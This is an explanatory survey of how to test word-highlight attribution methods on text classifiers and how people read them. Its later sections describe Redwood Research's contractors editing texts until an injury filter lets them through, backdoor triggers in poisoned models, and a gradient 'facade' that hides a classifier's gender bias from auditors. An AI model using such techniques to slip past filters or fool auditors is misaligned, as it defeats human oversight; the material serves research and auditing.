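Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the top-scoring words from every text in the training and test sets, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. Retraining ensures that the classifier is tested on the same kind of gapped text it was trained on. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the score found the useful words. Bastings and colleagues trace this kind of test to image research by Hooker's group.

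Redundant words are a serious problem for this test. Suppose every positive review contains both "amazing" and "superb", and a score correctly identifies "amazing" as the word the original classifier relies on. With "amazing" removed, the retrained classifier can learn "superb" instead and be just as accurate, so the score appears useless. The recursive form of the test reduces this problem by removing a small share of the words, retraining, computing new scores on the retrained classifier and repeating. "Superb" should then get a high score in the second round, and accuracy should fall once both words are gone. Madsen's group applied this form to LSTM classifiers in 2021 and concluded that the methods' performance depends on the task, as Bastings and colleagues also found.

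Retraining also doesn't directly test which words the original classifier used, because the new classifier's accuracy depends on which information remains in the dataset. If a method removes many words from positive reviews and few from negative ones, the new classifier can learn to predict the label by counting gaps, which keeps accuracy high and makes the method look worse than it is. A full comparison takes a lot of computation because it needs a new training run for every method and removal level.

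### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested scores without retraining the classifier or breaking up sentences. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined ten at a time and classified the mixture. If the classifier labelled a mixture "electronics", a hit meant that the highest-scoring word came from a sentence originally in an electronics post. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp (two classes) and newsgroup posts (twenty topics). The table gives the share of hits as a range over four recurrent or similar networks and one convolutional network.

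| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Gradient score (L2) | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.70–0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It runs the classifier on random stretches of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs.

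The gradient score was almost perfect on BERT in the planted test, but on Yelp it did no better than picking a word at random. Some of this difference must be due to the networks, since Bastings and colleagues also found the score weak on LSTMs. The tests also differ in whether the sign of a word's effect matters. A hybrid review mixes praise and complaints, and the gradient score has no sign, so it can rank a strong complaint highest when the verdict is "positive". In the planted test, the decisive tokens support the predicted label, so ignoring the sign does no harm. Together, the results suggest that gradient scores are better at finding an unknown cue than at explaining which words favoured a verdict.

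Leave-one-out was erratic. On the LSTM, it scored 0.54 for newsgroup posts. Deleting seven words at a time raised the score to 0.77. Poerner and colleagues suggest that redundant evidence is one reason.

The expected answer in this test is only approximately right, because a positive review may contain a complaint and most reviews contain neutral sentences. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute figures literally, though they consider comparisons between methods valid. The test also uses only the highest-scoring word.

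Their other experiment needed no changes to the text. The network read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, so the highest-scoring word should usually be the subject. On the LSTM, the top word was the subject 63% of the time for the gradient score and 73% for gradient times input, compared with 27% for a random word. Leave-one-out reached 79% by dropping words and 86% by zeroing their embeddings, probably because dropping a word damages the grammar more. Here too the expected answer has exceptions. For example, in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good sign of a plural.

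### Agreement with people and between methods

Human marks can mislead, as the surname "Kolstad" in the newsgroup data shows. The name appears 13 times, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier could easily learn it as a sign of electronics. One method highlighted the name and the human annotator did not, so a comparison with human marks would count a probably correct highlight as an error.

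Agreement between methods is no safer a test, because closely related methods can share the same fault. On short reviews with a single planted token, two such methods, integrated gradients with a zero reference and gradient times input, both missed the token 71% of the time on BERT.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar pattern inside GPT-2, a small language model. They scored internal features instead of words, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of short film reviews from 116 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. They scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, a package that estimates Shapley values. Then they changed each feature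 inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely GPT-2 was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful".

The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input, and the last was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the three predicted the direction of the effects. This is good evidence that agreement between the methods proves little. It is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because the scores explained the small classifier while the measurements came from GPT-2's output, and a feature could matter to one model but not the other.

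In the same paper, Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a test with known answers. They added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. They measured the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so 0.5 means guessing. SHAP scored 0.79 for added clauses but only 0.52 for deleted words, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. High scores may therefore be better at showing what is present than what is missing.

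### Results on larger language models

Many classifiers are now decoder models, which read a prompt containing the review and produce a label as the next token. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested several scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens in the review, then zeroed all the review's tokens except those, leaving the rest of the prompt intact. Each test produces a curve, and each result below is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better.

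| Method | Film-review sentiment (IMDb) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Gradient score | 0.06 | −3.27 |
| Gradient times input | 1.69 | 29.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.12 | 61.61 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 30.17 | 74.78 |

On sentiment, the gradient score and gradient times input did about as well as random numbers. Jantsch and colleagues say they did worse than on SQuAD because evidence is spread through a review, while the answer to a question usually sits in one phrase. Redundancy would have the same effect, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because their own method did much better on the same reviews. The test has the usual faults of deletion with zeroed embeddings, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gradient score that works on BERT will work on Llama.

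The way a test chooses which words to keep can determine which scoring method does best. Some recent evaluations keep each word with a probability equal to its score, which avoids a sharp cutoff. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with higher average scores therefore keeps more words. On long film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words and the gradient score about 21. The random scores also did better on the sufficiency test (0.132 against 0.087), mostly because they left more of the review in place.

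Their solution is to raise every score to a power α chosen so that

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words, sᵢ is the score of word i, between 0 and 1, and π is the share of words to keep. The power changes the average but not the order of the words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, both gradient scores beat random scores at keeping sufficient words, on short and long film reviews and on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. In the comprehensiveness test, however, random scores beat both gradient scores on short reviews for both models. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order, which matters to anyone who reads only the five brightest words.

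### Planted words in newer experiments

None of these tests on Llama and Mistral used words known to be decisive. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) seem to have come closest to repeating the planted test on a generative language model. They used GPT-2, an old model from 2019, but their shortcut is more natural. They paired one actor's name with positive reviews and another's with negative ones, and inserted the names into about 0.3% of the training reviews.

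That was enough to influence the classifier's predictions without fully determining them. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% with the original actor's name to 33% with the "positive" name. On positive reviews, it fell from 84% to 54% with the "negative" name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the classifier got every review with a contrary name wrong. Eshuijs and colleagues then swapped internal signals between runs and traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers. They built a token score from those heads and report that it detects such shortcuts effectively.

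Security researchers study another kind of planted word, the secret trigger of a backdoored model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) trained BERT on poisoned film reviews and combined gradients with attention in one score. In "a lead actress who is tq out of her depth", the trigger "tq" stood out clearly from the other tokens. This fits the earlier BERT results, but the combined score does not show whether the gradient alone would have identified the trigger.

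A high gradient-based score can also mark an effect of the trigger instead of the cause of the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to French when a trigger appears. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three internal features ranked in the top 20 by score on 92%, 92% and 68% of the triggered prompts. The paper warns that such a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. Although these are internal features, not input words, the result is a reason for a planted experiment to also change the suspected cause and check how the output responds.

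We therefore don't know whether the L2 gradient score would find planted tokens in a current decoder model as reliably as it did in BERT. Anyone who can fine-tune such a model could test this without difficulty.

### A small test for your own classifier

Anyone who can retrain a copy of their classifier can run the planted test on it. If there is time for only one test, a two-token shortcut is a better choice than a single-token one, because success with single tokens did not carry over to pairs.

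1. Add two invented tokens to the vocabulary, so that the software doesn't split them into pieces. Build an ordered-pair shortcut as described above, with about one planted text for every five ordinary ones, and put single tokens into some ordinary texts.
2. Retrain a copy with the usual settings. Its accuracy on ordinary texts should stay within about a point of the original's.
3. Make 200 new texts with the shortcut, half of them with a label that contradicts the original one. The copy should get at least 99% right and the original classifier about 50%.
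4. Score the 200 texts with every method under consideration, including leave-one-out and a random ranking. Use log-odds, since the copy will be very confident, and leave out the start and end markers.
5. Compare precision at 2 and mean rank, separately for the texts where the shortcut agrees with the original label and those where it doesn't.

With 200 texts, a precision near 0.9 is uncertain by about four percentage points, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The result applies to this kind of network and shortcut, so the test is worth repeating when the model changes.

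For a more natural cue, a tester can plant a name in a small share of the training texts, as Eshuijs and colleagues did. The classifier will not rely on the name every time, so the tester needs to measure its effect in each text by replacing it with a neutral name of the same length. A good score should rank the name near the top when the replacement changes the log-odds a lot, and a high score is a false alarm when they hardly change.

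A user of a commercial service cannot retrain the model but can still test a score on hybrid documents. Each hybrid joins five sentences from clearly positive reviews and five from clearly negative ones in random order. The user then checks whether the highest-scoring word comes from a review whose sentiment matches the model's prediction. A random word would do so about half the time. With leave-one-out, 100 hybrids of 150 words take 15,100 runs. The user can first delete one sentence at a time, which takes only 1,100 runs. If the highest-scoring sentence often comes from a review with the opposite sentiment, there is little point in scoring single words.

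## How people use word highlights to find a classifier's failures

Saliency scores can help people find texts that a classifier gets wrong by showing them which words to change. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used gradient scores this way in 2022. The highlights were only hints about where to edit, and the classifier immediately rescored each edited text. Someone who reads highlights as an explanation usually has no such check, so it matters more that they read the colours correctly and that the gradients accurately reflect each word's effect on the classifier.

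### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter a story generator's output. The generator read three sentences of a story and added one more, and the classifier had to reject any addition that introduced an injury. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. The task was a harmless stand-in for situations where a single mistake by an AI system could be catastrophic, so the researchers cared more about rare failures than about average accuracy.

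The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, with 304 million parameters. The filter accepted a sentence only if the classifier gave it less than about a 0.2% probability of being injurious. This threshold rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences but let through only two of the 2,447 injurious ones in a test set of about 100,000. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000.

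The researchers therefore paid contractors to look for failures, then retrained the classifier on what they found, a procedure known as adversarial training. The added data came from contractors working unaided, paraphrases of their examples by the language model GPT-3, and contractors using an editing tool. These sources supplied about 19,000 of the final classifier's 166,210 training examples.

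### The editing tool

A contractor using the tool started with a text that described an injury and edited it until the classifier accepted it, while keeping the injury. The classifier's score updated after each change, and other contractors later checked that the injury was still there. The tool offered two kinds of help:

- **Highlights.** Yellow marked the tokens most likely to affect the classifier's output.
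- **Replacements.** Clicking on a token opened a list of alternatives that a second language model considered plausible in that place. The tool sorted them by how much they lowered the classifier's score. It could also suggest words to insert.

The highlights used the gradient score, which helps find promising places to edit but can misjudge a particular replacement. The replacement list compensated for this because, as Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, its order reflected the score the classifier would give after each substitution. He described the highlights as "a rough guide" to which tokens to consider. A misleading highlight would have wasted a click and a few seconds of the contractor's time, since the list would then offer nothing useful.

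The paper names no other saliency score, but the researchers did try some. In the forum discussion of Redwood Research's report, a commenter recommended a score called normgrad, and Ziegler replied that the team had tried "one or two other saliency scores". He did not name them or give results. In the commenter's version, normgrad multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient, squares the products and adds them up:

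normgrad = Σ (gⱼxⱼ)²

Squaring stops positive and negative products from cancelling, but normgrad can still miss a word worth replacing. For "movie" in the earlier worked example, normgrad is 0 and the plain gradient score is 2, so the plain score seems better for deciding which word to replace.

### How long it took to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time that contractors needed to find one failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

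| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool reduced the time needed to find a failure by 35% before adversarial training and by 41% after it. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool. Before this comparison, Ziegler had guessed in the forum discussion that the replacement feature alone made the search about ten times as fast.

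In Redwood Research's first post, a search with the tool took 13 minutes of a contractor's time and cost about $8, roughly 1,000 times less than random sampling. A commenter objected that people without the tool would also do far better than random sampling, and the table confirms this. Their searches took 20 minutes, which cost about $12 at the same rate of pay. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from having people look for failures deliberately, and the tool added a useful but much smaller saving.

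Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. It had no measurable effect on ordinary text, where the final classifier also missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples.

### A more cautious assessment

The researchers later added a note to their first post calling its tone "overly positive". In a follow-up post, Redwood Research said the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. After the paper came out, one of the team spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a text containing an unmistakable death. The final classifier gave the text a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

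Most of the failures that contractors found were much less clear, often involving an indirect or ambiguous injury, partly because the instructions rewarded low scores rather than clear injuries. The researchers suspect that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the edited texts. If so, the longer search times overstate how much better it became at recognising injuries.

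The tool's measured benefit therefore applies mainly to borderline failures. The researchers guess that the benefit would be much larger for blatant failures, since their own example took several passes of replacing words with the best suggestions. That is plausible, but they did not time anyone doing the same job without the tool.

### Highlights or replacements?

The experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the highlights, because contractors had either the whole tool or none of it. Redwood Research acknowledges it did not analyse the effect of individual features.

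The replacement list probably helped contractors more than the highlights did. It showed them what to write and how the classifier would respond, while a highlight only suggested where to look. Ziegler's guess of a tenfold speed-up and the account of the 40-minute example both refer to replacements. A future study could test this by giving some contractors only the highlights and others only the list. A third group could get the list with randomly chosen highlights, to test whether the gradient score was any better than chance at choosing which words to highlight.

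A separate experiment also raises doubts about relying on highlights alone. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its original verdict of "genuine" or "fake". When the classifier was BERT, participants did no better with popular methods that explain one review at a time than with no explanation. But they did much better with explanations from a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. Those explanations gave each word one weight for all reviews.

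The difference may arise because a general list of weights can suggest words to add, as Redwood's replacement list did, whereas highlights cover only words already in the text. The comparison with Redwood's tool is loose, however. Redwood's contractors saw the highlights while they edited, but Arora and colleagues provided the explanations in a training phase and measured the edits in a later test, so their result mainly concerns what people learn about a classifier from highlights.

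Highlights may be more useful when the classifier is right. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) studied people who had to spot fake hotel reviews themselves, with highlights from a classifier that was 87% accurate. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations of text classifiers can benefit people. But an accurate classifier's highlights give people a hint about the answer, which doesn't help them find the cases where the classifier is wrong.

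### How people misread highlights

Readers may misread the colours even if the score behind them is faithful. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to a sentiment classifier.

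The researchers chose the shades at random, so long words, for example, were no redder on average than short ones. If participants consistently rated long words higher, the cause had to be how people read the display. The researchers analysed the 7,500 ratings with a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and for differences in how individuals use a rating scale.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect, as it should, but several other things also shifted the ratings:

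- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise.
- **Sentence length.** The same shade got lower ratings in longer sentences.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour justified.
- **Other words' colours.** A word's rating depended on how its shade ranked within the sentence.
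- **Order.** Ratings rose over the course of the session.

The effect of sentiment is the most worrying for someone looking for failures. Participants seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would have used to judge the review, which is not what they were asked. One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they saw no obvious reason for it to matter. A developer who reads highlights this way could overlook a real failure.

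Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and order again affected the ratings, and so did a word's position in the sentence, which had made no significant difference in English. In a further English study, 60 people rated sentences coloured by integrated gradients instead of at random. Word length, the only distortion found in all three studies, still affected the ratings, as did colour rank. Sentiment, sentence length and order had no significant effect, but only a third of that study's 9,000 ratings used the ordinary colours, so it could easily have missed small effects.

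### Highlighted neighbours

The colours of adjacent words also affect how people read a highlight. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 crowdworkers to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, with highlights that supposedly came from a fact-checking model. Sixty-four people saw random scores and 36 saw scores from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The word-length effect appeared again in both groups.

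With random scores, the effect of a neighbour depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. In a phrase such as "New York", a darker "New" made "York" seem more important, and a paler "New" made it seem less important. Only the word on the left had this effect, and only when the rated word had a medium shade. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, and a word looked less important beside a darker one.

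The pattern was different with SHAP scores, where neighbours on the right within a phrase could raise or lower the rating. The researchers suggest this is because SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other. They present their study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting. That limited claim seems right, since the details varied even between their two experiments.

Leave-one-out and gradient scores do not show whether "New" and "York" act together in the classifier, but readers seem to read the two words' highlights as a combined effect anyway. Scoring the phrase as a unit would at least give them a measured value for the two words together.

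### Bars instead of colours

Schuff and colleagues tested bar charts as a remedy. Each word got a bar in a separate area, with the same width for every word and a fixed scale from 0 to 1. This almost completely removed the effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained, including the effect of a word's rank within its sentence, which they had expected the fixed scale to remove.

They also tried correcting the colours. They used their first study to predict which words people would overrate, then made those words paler. This removed the effect of order but replaced the old word-length distortion with a new one. The corrected colours also no longer match the actual scores, which could confuse anyone who compares the two.

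People may not like bars, even if they read them more accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 article records by type of study, with highlights based on a model's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated background colours 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and bars 1.75. Bars also had the highest average frustration score, at 49, compared with 30 for background colours and 28 for plain text.

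This is consistent with the earlier result, because Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful people found the displays, not how accurately they read them. The study also had only five participants, who gave every kind of highlight low ratings. A reasonable compromise is to use colours for skimming and a sorted list of scores for comparing words, since a list gives short words such as "he" and "not" as much space as long ones.

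### A model with misleading gradients

In the cases so far, nobody had deliberately manipulated the gradients. But Wang and colleagues showed that a developer can change a model's gradients almost at will while leaving its predictions nearly the same.

A function can have small values and steep slopes. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000x) never goes above 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a classifier's logit would hardly ever change the prediction, but at many points its slope would be much larger than the logit's ordinary slope of 1 or 2.

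Wang and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a facade, to behave in a similar way, and added its output to that of a normal BERT classifier. They trained the facade to give high saliency scores to chosen tokens, such as the first word of a text or common words like "the", and to assign equal probabilities to all classes so that it would not affect the combined prediction. Adding the outputs also adds the gradients, and the facade's were much larger, so they dominated the combined saliency scores.

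The table shows how often the first word of a sentence got the highest saliency score for a sentiment classifier. Gradient times input uses absolute values here, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. For the last column, the researchers also retrained the original classifier to have smaller gradients before adding the facade.

| Method | Original classifier | With facade | With facade and smaller original gradients |
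|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

The classifier's accuracy stayed between 92.4% and 92.8% throughout. Integrated gradients resisted the basic manipulation well because its scores add up to a change in output, and a facade whose output barely changes adds little to that total. The last column shows the limits of this protection.

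The table has no row for the plain gradient score, but another of their tests suggests that it is just as vulnerable. They repeatedly replaced the token with the largest gradient until the classifier's prediction changed. Without a facade, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the sentences. With a facade that favoured the first word, about the same share needed two, because the first replacement was usually spent on that word. With a facade that favoured common words, many more replacements were often needed. A facade would probably slow down users of an editing tool like Redwood's in the same way, but they would notice that changing the highlighted words had little effect.

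### Auditing someone else's model

An auditor who looks only at the highlights is at greater risk of being misled. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians so that it would learn a strong gender bias. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" got gradient-times-input scores 15% above the average token's. When the researchers added the facade they had already trained for their sentiment classifier, those scores fell to 56% below the average. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, and nothing in the procedure was meant to remove the bias.

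An auditor could not easily find the facade by examining the weights, because it can be interwoven with the original network to form a model that is the size of a standard BERT model and runs on the usual code. Retraining might remove the facade, but it would also change the model under audit. If the highlights then looked different, the auditor would not know whether this was because the facade was gone or because the model itself had changed.

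Methods that use only the classifier's outputs, such as leave-one-out and LIME, are not affected by misleading gradients. But other researchers have made LIME and SHAP give misleading results by different means, and Wang and colleagues do not know whether a single model could make every method misleading at once. They recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. If the methods disagree, the model needs a closer look, but it may not have been manipulated. Saturation and redundant words can also cause disagreement in a model that nobody has manipulated.

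An auditor who suspects a particular bias should test it directly. For the biographies, this means swapping the male and female pronouns in each text, running the classifier again and recording the change in log-odds. If the log-odds of "surgeon" consistently fall when "he" becomes "she", the classifier uses gender, even if the highlights don't show it. The test takes two runs per biography and doesn't require access to the weights. It can only confirm or rule out a cue the auditor has already thought of, so it is worth running leave-one-out on a large sample of texts first to look for others.
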